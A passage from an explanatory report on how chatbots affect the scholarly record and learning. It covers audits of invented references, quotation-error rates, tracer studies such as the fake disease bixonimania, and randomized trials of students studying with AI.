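It seems reasonable to treat Topaz's count as a minimum for biomedicine and Zhao and colleagues' as an estimate that could be too high or too low. The two teams agree much better on timing. Both found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, although one compared titles with a baseline and the other compared titles with identifiers. A method that misses most invented references can still measure their growth correctly if the share it misses stays constant. Neither team could show what caused any particular invented reference, and Topaz's team also named paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible source.

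### From 17% to 0.14%

An audit can also err in the other direction. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, a researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers about language models pointed to works that could not be found. İlter called this an "equilibrium of decay", argued that the true figure was probably higher, and modelled how such errors would accumulate as surveys copied from one another. İlter rechecked the data after a reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the errors.

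The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), appeared in November and puts the rate for the same 50 papers at 0.14%.

The original program had read the citations from PDF files, and extracting text from a PDF often deletes the spaces between words. A reference commonly ends with a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publication's record, followed by a web address. When the space between them disappeared, the program read both as one long code that led nowhere, and recorded the identifier as invented. Titles that had lost their spaces also failed to match. The program sometimes treated pieces of tables and captions as references.

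İlter traced all 939 supposed phantoms, and none was an invented reference. Of the 939, 731 matched a reference in the papers' source files, and an automatic check confirmed that 652 of those 731 cited real works correctly. The other 208 phantoms matched no reference at all.

The program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 papers contained a third of the references. Two other mistakes affected the interpretation. İlter had described a stable trend over 16 months, but the papers spanned only four and a half. The archived data also did not reproduce the statistics for individual papers.

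For the new audit, İlter took the reference lists from the files the authors had typed them in. The lists contained 9,281 references, 9,012 of them to scholarly works that could be checked. A program looked up each of these by its identifier and title. It recorded "not found" separately from "could not check", so a failed database connection never counted as evidence of invention. The program verified 8,645 references. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful ones with help from Claude and concluded that 13 were invented.

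Nine of the 13 are what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine plausible details, some of them from real publications, to describe a publication that does not exist. One cites a paper on ContrastiveMix, a real method, as work on understanding multilingual speech by Lin, Chen and Liu. The real paper is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about searching for information across languages. Another gives the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a well-known paper, but has invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who followed that number would find a real paper on the right subject and might stop checking.

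Chimeric references are also hard for software to detect. The new audit's first automatic pass put only five of the 13 invented references in the categories for suspected inventions. The other eight looked like slight misquotations of real titles. An automatic comparison of authors then flagged only two of the nine chimeras, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

Eleven of the 13 invented references are in two papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly across many. With so few cases, a single paper can change the result a great deal. Leaving out the survey that contains seven of the 13 would lower the rate to about 0.07%. İlter gives a margin of error of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the formula treats references as independent, so the real uncertainty is wider. No second person checked the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, 0.39%, is nearly three times İlter's,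 a modest difference for a sample of 50 papers on one subject.

İlter's mistake could also affect the larger audits. Zhao and colleagues read source files for 61% of their arXiv papers, but they too used software to extract references from the PDFs of the rest. Subtracting their 2021 baseline gives them some protection, because it cancels out extraction errors that were equally common then. İlter's original audit had no earlier period to subtract.

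### Why most flags are false

Even software that reads references correctly can exaggerate the problem, because invented references are rare. Suppose that 0.14% of references are invented, and that a checker catches 90% of the inventions and wrongly flags 1% of real references. Out of 100,000 references:

| | References | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 140 | 126 |
| Real | 99,860 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,125 |

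The checker flags 1.1% of references as invented, eight times the true rate, and 89% of those flags are false. Catching every invented reference would hardly help, because it would add only about 14 correct flags per 100,000 references. Cutting false alarms from 1% of real references to 0.01% would leave about ten per 100,000, and more than nine in ten flags would be correct.

Someone who knows how often the checker errs can correct the reported rate. If r is the true rate of invention, s the share of inventions that the checker catches and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then the reported rate m is

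m = s × r + f × (1 − r), and so r = (m − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (1.125% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives back 0.14%. A simpler version of this correction subtracts a baseline, using the unmatched share from before chatbots as f.

The correction works only if f stays the same. Suppose that database coverage worsens and the checker now wrongly flags 1.2% of real references, while the analyst still assumes 1%. The estimate more than doubles, to 0.36%, although authors are inventing no more references than before. A change of 0.2 percentage points would be too small to notice in most uses of a database. Zhao and colleagues' excess for PubMed Central is only 0.27%, so their result depends heavily on a stable baseline.

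Checking every flag by hand avoids this problem but takes a lot of labour. For the second part of their study, Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security through an automatic checker, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for the flagged sources. Of these, 1,301 were real works and 490 were websites, software or other non-academic sources. The other 739, or 29%, were invalid, including 136 that were real works cited with seriously wrong details.

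Authors and editors can now run similar checks themselves, but the tools raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, July 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references. At that rate, an author with 50 sound references would get about 14 false warnings. The test used only three documents, so the ranking of the tools could easily change, but none came close to the accuracy needed when faulty references are rare.

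### Conferences and computing education

Hand-checked audits of single fields cover fewer papers but give more reliable counts. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid citation in an average of 0.89% of conference papers from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. The earlier rate barely changed when ChatGPT arrived, so only the rise in 2025 might be due to chatbots. Some untraceable references predate chatbots, and authors may have produced them by citing internal documents or copying someone else's mistake. The team traced one wrong title, which appeared in 16 papers, to the citation button on OpenReview, a peer-review website.

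In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with an invented reference. Naddaf and Quill report that the share of papers affected rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classed 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. GPTZero sells software for detecting such references, so it gains from finding them, but it published the full list, so anyone can check it.

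In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched computing education research published since 2021 for invented references. They counted a reference as invented only if they could show that some of its details were false, such as a page range on which no article begins. Of 464 candidates, 30 met this standard, and they appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. Papers at the field's main annual symposium contained three of these references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. In 17 of the 30, the title was real but some or all of the listed authors were false, so a check that matched only titles would have missed more than half of them.

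| Audit | Publications | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Ansari, from GPTZero's data | NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conference papers, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | All subjects, five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing-education symposium papers, 2026 | 2.3% |
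| Sakai and colleagues | Language-technology conference papers, 2025 | 2.6% |

The audits' definitions differ a little, and the figure from Xu and colleagues includes some errors that people made without chatbots. Still, all the audits except Topaz's found that between about 1% and 3% of papers were affected. Four of the five come from computing, where authors took up chatbots early, so other fields may well have lower rates.

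### Inventions that look real in a search

Once a paper with an invented reference is online, the invented work can get its own entry in Google Scholar, which lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that, since 2024, a growing share of references in all four archives have such an entry but match no real publication. An author who searches for a doubtful reference may see the entry and conclude that the work exists.

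Not every untraceable reference comes from a chatbot. Xu and colleagues describe a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that the same group of researchers has repeatedly cited. The journal's archive contains no such article, and the cited volume and page numbers do not match that year. Xu and colleagues suspect that it may be an internal paper that outsiders cannot see.

The entries could also make future audits less accurate. The final step of Zhao and colleagues' search accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title. An invented reference that enough authors copied would pass this test and go uncounted, so the measured rate could fall as invented references became established. Auditors could avoid this by accepting only records that lead to the work itself, but they would then have to check a larger number of obscure but real works by hand.

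Ansari found one invented reference that may already have spread. The reference, in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, had appeared word for word in the first version of another research group's preprint. Later versions of the preprint corrected it. Ansari thinks a language model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it, but an author could also have copied it.

### What an invented reference shows about a paper

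Nobody can have read the work cited in an invented reference, but the sentence it supports may still be true. "Handwashing reduces infections" is true even if the reference after it is invented. None of these audits checked whether the claims attached to invented references were correct, so they measure damage to the sourcing of scientific claims, not the number of false claims.

The harm an invented reference does depends on its role in the paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, found that a dental journal had cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. Naddaf and Quill report that a chatbot had suggested the reference, and that the journal corrected it about two months after Cabanac reported it. A co-author said the reference did not affect the conclusions. By contrast, Topaz's team found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references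 they checked were invented, which gives readers little reason to trust anything in it.

Invented references are especially worrying in review articles, because a review's references serve as its data. If a review counts an invented study among those that favour a treatment, its conclusion rests partly on evidence that doesn't exist. Topaz's team found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other kinds. Reviews also tend to cite more works, so their rate per reference may be no higher. Some invented references have already reached systematic reviews that inform medical care, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

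Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who have both edited leading medical journals, want journals to retract every affected paper. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction is fairer when a paper has only one or two invented references and they are incidental to its findings. That may be true of many affected papers, since 91% contain only one or two. When the audit ended in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Most of the invented references were recent and perhaps nobody had reported them, so the check would have to be repeated in a few years to show whether they last.

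Invented references are also a small part of a larger problem. Topaz's team cites earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, so older kinds of mistake are far more common than inventions. None of the audits here tested whether chatbots have reduced those mistakes by formatting references correctly or finding relevant papers that authors would have missed. The audits also don't count quotation errors, in which a real work fails to support the claim attached to it. If journals adopt automatic checks, invented references could fall to almost zero while quotation errors continued to rise.

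## Can subtler errors be traced as they spread?

Quotation errors take longer to find than invented references because someone has to read the cited work. Researchers have checked quotations in medical journals this way since the 1980s. In an early audit, they checked a claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and found that the cited sources never mentioned the syndrome. They classed this as a major error. A minor error doesn't invalidate the main claim, as when an author wrote of 42 patients but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

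### The error rate before chatbots

The often-repeated figure of one error in four comes from *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), which combined 28 studies covering a total of 7,321 references. It estimated that 25.4% of the references were wrong to some degree and 11.9% were seriously wrong. At that rate of serious errors, about six references in an article with 50 would not support the text at all.

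Ten years later, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) updated the review with 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. The rate was lower than the original 25.4% because the method had changed, not because authors had become more careful. Most of the early studies divided the number of errors by the number of works in the reference list, but authors cite the average work about 1.6 times in a paper. The update divided by the number of quotations in the text, and estimated that number where a study did not report it. Recalculating the original 28 studies this way gave a rate of 17.0%. Anyone who compares errors per quotation in papers from 2026 with the better-known 25.4% could therefore mistake the change in method for an improvement of eight percentage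 points.

Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the rate of quotation errors between 1984 and 2022, although their margin of error allows for a fall of about four percentage points per decade or a rise of three. They suspect their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI, which makes it a useful baseline, but rates vary widely between individual studies. They calculate that a new study of the same kind could find any rate from 5% to 46% and still fit the earlier pattern, so a team that checked one journal in 2026 and found 30% would learn almost nothing about the effect of chatbots.

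Error rates outside medicine look similar. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 81.2% of citations accurate in eight psychology journals, and another that found errors in 25% of citations in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

Of quotations in medical articles, 8% are seriously wrong, which is about thirty times the highest estimate of invented references in biomedical articles. If chatbots raised that rate to 9%, they would add nearly four times as many bad citations as all invented references combined. As with an invented reference, the claim a wrong quotation is meant to support may still be true, and there is little firm evidence about the consequences. In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message and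 74% moderately important.

### A blinded comparison

Because the medical baseline stops in 2022, only new data can show whether quotation errors have changed since. Researchers could draw random quotations from the same journals in two periods, such as 2019–2021 and 2025–2027, and have two people compare each one with the cited work. Neither person should know when the citing paper appeared, because someone who expects chatbots to do harm might judge recent papers more strictly.

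The sample should include only works published before 2019, because a quotation from a 2024 article obviously comes from the later period even if the date is removed from the paper. The comparison would therefore miss errors about new research, which matters because language models do worse on recent facts.

The sample would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 8% to 10%, the team would need about 3,200 quotations from each period, and more if errors cluster in carelessly written papers. Detecting a rise to 12% would take only about 900 from each.

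Even a clear rise would not prove that chatbots caused it. Few recent papers written without AI help are left for comparison. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Samples from every year would help, because a rise that began in 2018 could not be due to ChatGPT.

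### How real works get misquoted

An error rate alone could also hide a change in the kind of error. Chatbots might, for example, lead to fewer wrong numbers but more overstatement. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts misquotations into eight specific types and a ninth for anything else. The table gives examples, some from published papers and some made up as illustrations.

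| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | A key number changes | The source reports that 23% of patients died early or dropped out; the citation says 32% |
| Opposite | The finding reverses | The source found a protein mostly in the colon; the citation says it was absent from the gut |
| Entity error | A name, place or thing changes | The source used DeepSeek; the citation says ChatGPT |
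| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | "Human-made consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" |
| Over-generalisation | A specific finding becomes a broad one | A result about Twitter becomes one about all social media |
| Over-specific | A general finding becomes too narrow | A survey of past practice becomes a recommended number |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | The source shows that exercise helps sleep; the citation adds memory |
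| No evidence | Nothing in the source supports the claim | A paper on moth pheromones supports a claim about electronics |

A study of focus groups, the group interviews that social scientists use, counted how many groups other researchers had held and found anything from one to 96. It recommended no number. The same researchers later checked 205 articles that referred to the study and found that 50.7% had presented its description of past practice as advice.

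Liu and colleagues then tested whether language models could spot such errors. They gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with the relevant passage from the source, and scored the models with F1, which is high only if a model finds most cases and raises few false alarms. With step-by-step reasoning, the models scored between 92% and 97% at telling correct citations from incorrect ones, but only 47% to 60% at naming the type of error. They were weakest on distinctions such as partial evidence. They also tended to correct an odd phrase or a wrong name in their reasoning before judging the citation, and so misjudged the error.

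The test was easier than checking a real paper. Researchers had made most of the errors by altering correct citations, and nearly half were "no evidence" errors, which the models detected most easily. A checker working on a manuscript would first have to find the right passage in the cited work, or establish that none exists.

If performance held up on real papers, a larger share of flags would be correct when checking quotations than when checking for invented references, because quotation errors are more common. Out of 1,000 quotations at the medical baseline, a checker that catches 95% of wrong quotations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would flag about 162 of the 170 wrong ones and 42 of the 830 sound ones, so about four in five flags would be correct. Models could then make the blinded comparison affordable, if people checked the flags and a random sample of unflagged quotations from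 each year.

### Bixonimania

Counting quotation errors does not show where authors got them. One way to find out is to use a tracer, a distinctive false claim or phrase that researchers can follow from source to source. Mapmakers have long done something similar by adding fake streets to their maps. If one appears on a rival's map, the rival must have copied it.

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues invented a disease whose spread could be traced. They described bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink, in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

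Anyone who read the preprints carefully would have seen that they were jokes. The lead author's name means "lying loser". In *Bixonimania* (2024), the second preprint, the participants are "made-up individuals" and the funding comes from a Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. Some participants have skin types Q to Z, although the real scale has only six types, and the "blue" light has the wavelengths of green to red light. The reference list includes papers on bixonimania dated 2023, before the team had invented it.

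Chatbots soon presented the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini blamed excessive exposure to blue light. Some prompts named bixonimania, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when given only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after the conversation had ruled those out.

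The April answers predate the second preprint. Developers had little time to train new models on the first posts, so the chatbots probably found them through live web searches. Taking down a page removes it from future searches, but a model that learned the claim in training may keep repeating it.

In November 2024 the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India and found that those with more severe circles spent more time looking at screens. Shortly after attributing this to strain on the eye muscles, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. The invented disease therefore appeared to fit the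 real finding about screen time.

The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and notes that the authors disagreed. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint, now listed as *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), on 10 April, days after *Nature* reported on the experiment. The preprint had been online for almost two years.

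This sequence shows that the false disease passed from the web into chatbot answers and from a preprint into a journal, but not that a chatbot led to the journal citation. The three dermatologists may have asked a chatbot about blue light, or they may have found the preprint with an ordinary search and cited it without reading it closely. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the *Cureus* paper made chatbots present the disease as better established, but reports no measurements of their answers from before and after the paper appeared.

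People can spread a made-up disease without a chatbot's help. In 2015, satirists published a paper on a condition in which the heart sits in the abdomen. Ten years later, the journal *Medicine* published a supposed case of it. Retraction Watch (2025) reported suspicions that the images in the case report had been copied from the satire, and the journal retracted the case report a week later.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

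Tracers can also arise by accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that has appeared in papers where the authors probably meant scanning electron microscopy, a common way to photograph tiny structures. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated errors. Software that digitised papers from the 1950s read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

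Snoswell and colleagues had language models continue extracts from the original papers. Two older models, BERT and GPT-2, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It most likely came from Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages that developers use for training.

The experiment shows that the models had learned the phrase, but prompting them with an extract from one of the original papers gave them a strong hint. A model might complete that extract from memory and still write "scanning electron microscopy" when an author asks for help with a methods section. To estimate how often chatbots pass on the phrase, researchers would need to test them with ordinary requests like that one.

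A paper mill that reused its own text could also have spread the phrase without a chatbot. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds, Elsevier defends its use* describes the phrase as a possible sign of paper mills. A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed it in a 2022 paper and commented on it that November, the month ChatGPT came out. The paper matched an advertisement in Farsi that offered authorship for sale. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, searched for the phrase and found more papers, most of them with authors from Iran. He suggested that an AI model might have picked up the phrase from the bad scan and that a network of fraudsters might then have copied the model's text.

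Researchers could test these explanations against one another. If mistranslation is the main cause, the phrase should be rare among authors who do not work in Farsi. Papers from the same mill should also share other passages or cite the same unrelated work. If chatbots are spreading the phrase, it should increasingly appear in papers by unconnected authors. The early dates and the concentration in Iran support mistranslation and paper mills as the source of the first cases, but are weaker evidence about the later ones.

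### From sightings to rates

A successful tracer shows that an error can spread by a particular path, but not how much ordinary error spreads that way. Even if bixonimania had been chosen at random from all the false claims on the web, its one success would be statistically compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. It was not chosen at random, since journalists report on false claims that spread and seldom hear of those that disappear.

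Bixonimania may have spread unusually easily because a search for the word could initially return only what the team had written. A false claim about aspirin would compete with thousands of accurate pages. But Bixonimania's jokes also gave readers many chances to notice the hoax, so a serious preprint with one wrong number might have gone undetected for longer.

Researchers would need many tracers to estimate how often false claims spread. They could write 200 false claims that vary in plausibility and in how many accurate pages contradict them, then publish a random half and keep the rest private. They could use the private half to estimate how often chatbots produce the same claims by coincidence. If 30 of the 100 published claims and one of the private claims appeared in chatbot answers, publication would have raised the rate by 29 percentage points, give or take nine. If none of the published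 claims reached a journal, the true rate at which such claims reach journals could still be as high as 3%.

The team would ask the same chatbots the same questions every week and record each answer with its date, the model's version and the exact prompt. They would also record whether the chatbot presented the claim as fact, expressed doubt or identified it as false. They would include weeks when they didn't find the claim, because they need those to calculate how often it appears. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that peer reviewers stopped other manuscripts that cited bixonimania, but only the journals could confirm this.

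The team could distinguish chatbots' influence from human copying by asking AI companies not to crawl half of the published pages, while leaving all of them open to search engines and readers. If the companies complied, and claims on the pages open to their crawlers reached more papers than claims on the other half, chatbots would be the likely reason. After a fixed date, the team would label all the claims as false and track how long chatbots and authors kept repeating them.

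Planting false claims raises ethical problems even when the aim is to protect the public. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm, but a person with sore eyes could still have received a false diagnosis. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, classifies the chatbots' answers as harmful, although the experiment was designed to carry little risk. Publicity about the method could also help people who want to plant falsehoods for profit or propaganda.

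Disease is a poor subject for a tracer, because a false detail about something like the history of an imaginary footbridge would be far less likely to hurt anyone. Researchers could avoid falsehood by publishing true but obscure facts in distinctive wording and tracking where that wording reappears. This would show how text spreads, but not whether chatbots filter out false claims. If false claims are necessary, an independent ethics board could keep a sealed list of them and make sure the team removes them on time.

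### Counting the corrections

AI can also remove errors from the scientific record, including ones that long predate chatbots. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi and colleagues used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI research. Baethge and Jergas expect that uncritical use of AI could increase quotation errors, but they also advise editors and reviewers to consider using AI to check references.

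The two effects could cancel out. Suppose that chatbots raise the share of seriously wrong quotations in drafts from 8% to 10%, and that authors run some of the drafts through a checker that catches 80% of the errors. If authors fix three-quarters of what it catches, the checker removes 60% of the errors in those drafts. The published rate is then

10% × (1 − 0.6 × share of drafts checked).

The error rate returns to 8% if authors check a third of the drafts, and falls to 4% if they check them all. These inputs are invented, but they show why neither a test of chatbot drafts nor a test of checkers can measure the net effect. The blinded comparison of published papers would reflect both the added errors and those that authors fixed before publication.

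Errors already in print are harder to remove, because finding one doesn't oblige anyone to correct it. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about "vegetative electron microscopy" in one of its journals, the publisher defended the phrase as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, although the material came from bacteria. It later issued a correction. *RETRACTION* (2026) lists several reasons for withdrawing a paper on acne and insulin resistance, including references that did not support the study's rationale. The paper had been in print for two and a half years.

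The number of retractions and corrections is therefore a poor measure of damage. If people find 10 errors a year in an archive and a model then finds 100, corrections could increase tenfold while the archive becomes more accurate. Tracking a fixed set of known errors would be a better measure. For example, researchers could take the quotations from before 2022 that human raters judged seriously wrong, check every few years how many carry a correction, and count how many new papers repeat the uncorrected ones.

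## Do students who use chatbots know less afterwards?

If students let chatbots do work that would have taught them something, people could end up knowing less, even with every published record still accurate. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning students to study with or without a chatbot, then testing everyone without one, immediately afterwards and again after a delay.

Without random assignment, struggling students might use chatbots more, and users would then score lower even if chatbots helped. Testing students without the AI measures their own knowledge, and delaying the test measures how much of the lesson they remember.

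### Scores earned with the tool

Results can differ greatly between these stages. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a 2023 trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 practised Python over ten sessions. Those who could use OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code, did 1.67 SD better during practice, a very large difference. On a test without Codex straight afterwards, they did no better than the others (−0.05 SD). A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, but that result was only marginally significant.

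Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, found a similar gap across ten studies of programming students. They estimate that AI improved exam results by 0.14 SD overall, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.47. The gain was 0.76 SD in the three studies where the AI group could use its tools during the exam, but in the seven where it couldn't, the effect was −0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

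This feature accounted for 45% of the variation between the studies beyond what chance would produce. Course length, programming language and the students' level of education accounted for none of it. The overall figure of 0.14 is therefore an average of how well students program with AI and how well they program without it, and doesn't measure either one separately.

A score earned with AI is still useful to an employer whose staff will have AI at work, but it doesn't show whether those staff could tell when the AI was wrong.

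### Maths practice with GPT-4

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot lowered students' scores on exams they took without it. The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

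The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had textbooks and notes, a second had a chat window to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list from teachers of common student mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but never the full answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
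|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 64 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of about five points, or 0.19 SD. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized trials in education in which the median effect was a gain of 0.10 SD. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

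The students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor version overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Asking students whether chatbots help them learn is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

Bastani and colleagues sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic error 8% of the time. Students scored lower in practice on the problems it got wrong more often. Arithmetic errors lowered their scores about as much as wrong methods did, even though high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. This suggests that many students were copying the chatbot's answers.

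If students had also learned wrong methods from the chatbot, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched those it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this where the chatbot had used a wrong method, and only a marginal sign where it had made an arithmetic slip. They concluded that the loss came mainly from missed practice rather than misinformation.

That conclusion is plausible, but the estimates behind it are imprecise. They imply that a chatbot that never erred would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, and that wrong methods lowered them by another 1.2 and arithmetic slips by 0.8. Errors therefore account for a little over a third of the 5.5-point loss. But the margin of error for each figure includes zero, so errors could have caused most of the loss or none of it.

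Current models would get almost all of these problems right. That would remove the errors, but if Hila is right about incentives, it would also give students less reason to practise.

### A chatbot during a writing task

Contractor and Reyes found that AI improved learning in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words. About half could use any AI tool and received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The rest could search the web, read Wikipedia and use the college library. All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help. The researchers had not warned them about these later assessments, and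 none reported studying for them.

On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 SD. A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead of the other group's 50.0%, or 0.21 SD. The second result is less certain (p = 0.068), and the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 0.44 SD. The AI group's later essays were also rated higher, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty. Only about 70% of the students with access to AI used it, so the gain for those who did was probably larger.

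The immediate gain may have been inflated because students in the AI group were more likely to use forbidden help on the first test. This help is estimated to account for about a fifth of the gain, which fell to 0.15 SD when students who admitted to using it were excluded. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so forbidden help did not inflate that test's smaller result.

Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but the AI group spent about 48% of it writing, compared with 53% for the other group, and spent most of the difference reading and searching. This may be why the result differs from the one in Turkey, where students were supposed to learn by solving problems and the chatbot solved the problems for them. At Middlebury, much of the learning came from reading, and students most often asked the chatbot to explain what they had read.

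The chatbots' accuracy might also explain the different results. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish problems wrong, whereas GPT-4o was probably much more reliable on well-documented subjects such as CRISPR. Students at a selective American college may also use a chatbot more carefully than a typical teenager. The two trials differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

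### Asking for explanations or for answers

In the Middlebury students' chat logs, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, for example by asking what a term meant. Another 9% had it do the work for them, 27% did both, and the rest went off topic. The students who only delegated handed in essays that graders rated 1.50 SD better than those of the group without AI. When they wrote without AI a week later, their essays were 0.14 SD worse. Their test scores fell from 0.29 SD above the other group's on the first test to 0.24 SD below on the second. Students who used AI only for explanations were 0.34 SD ahead on the first test and still 0.24 SD ahead on the second.

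Only around six students delegated everything, 9% of the roughly 70 who used the account. They also chose to delegate, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model:

knowledge = a × reading + b × writing

essay quality = writing + c × knowledge

Here "reading" and "writing" are the student's efforts, and a, b and c measure how much each contributes. A chatbot that explains things raises a, so every minute of reading teaches more. If a chatbot writes the essay, the essay's quality no longer depends on the student's effort. Before chatbots, even students who cared only about the grade had to read and write to earn it, and they learned something by doing so. If such students can delegate the essay, they have no reason to read or write, and in the model they learn nothing. The researchers built the model to explain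 their own results, so those results can't also serve as a test of it.

Better evidence comes from experiments that steer randomly chosen students towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six that compared students using an AI tool with students using the same tool plus hints, prompts, written guidance or a note-taking requirement. In four, the steered students scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where students with the tutor version scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the plain chatbot. In the other two, steering made no detectable difference. In one of those, at the University of Nottingham, students learning Esperanto pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT after reading advice on how to learn with it, but their exam scores were no higher.

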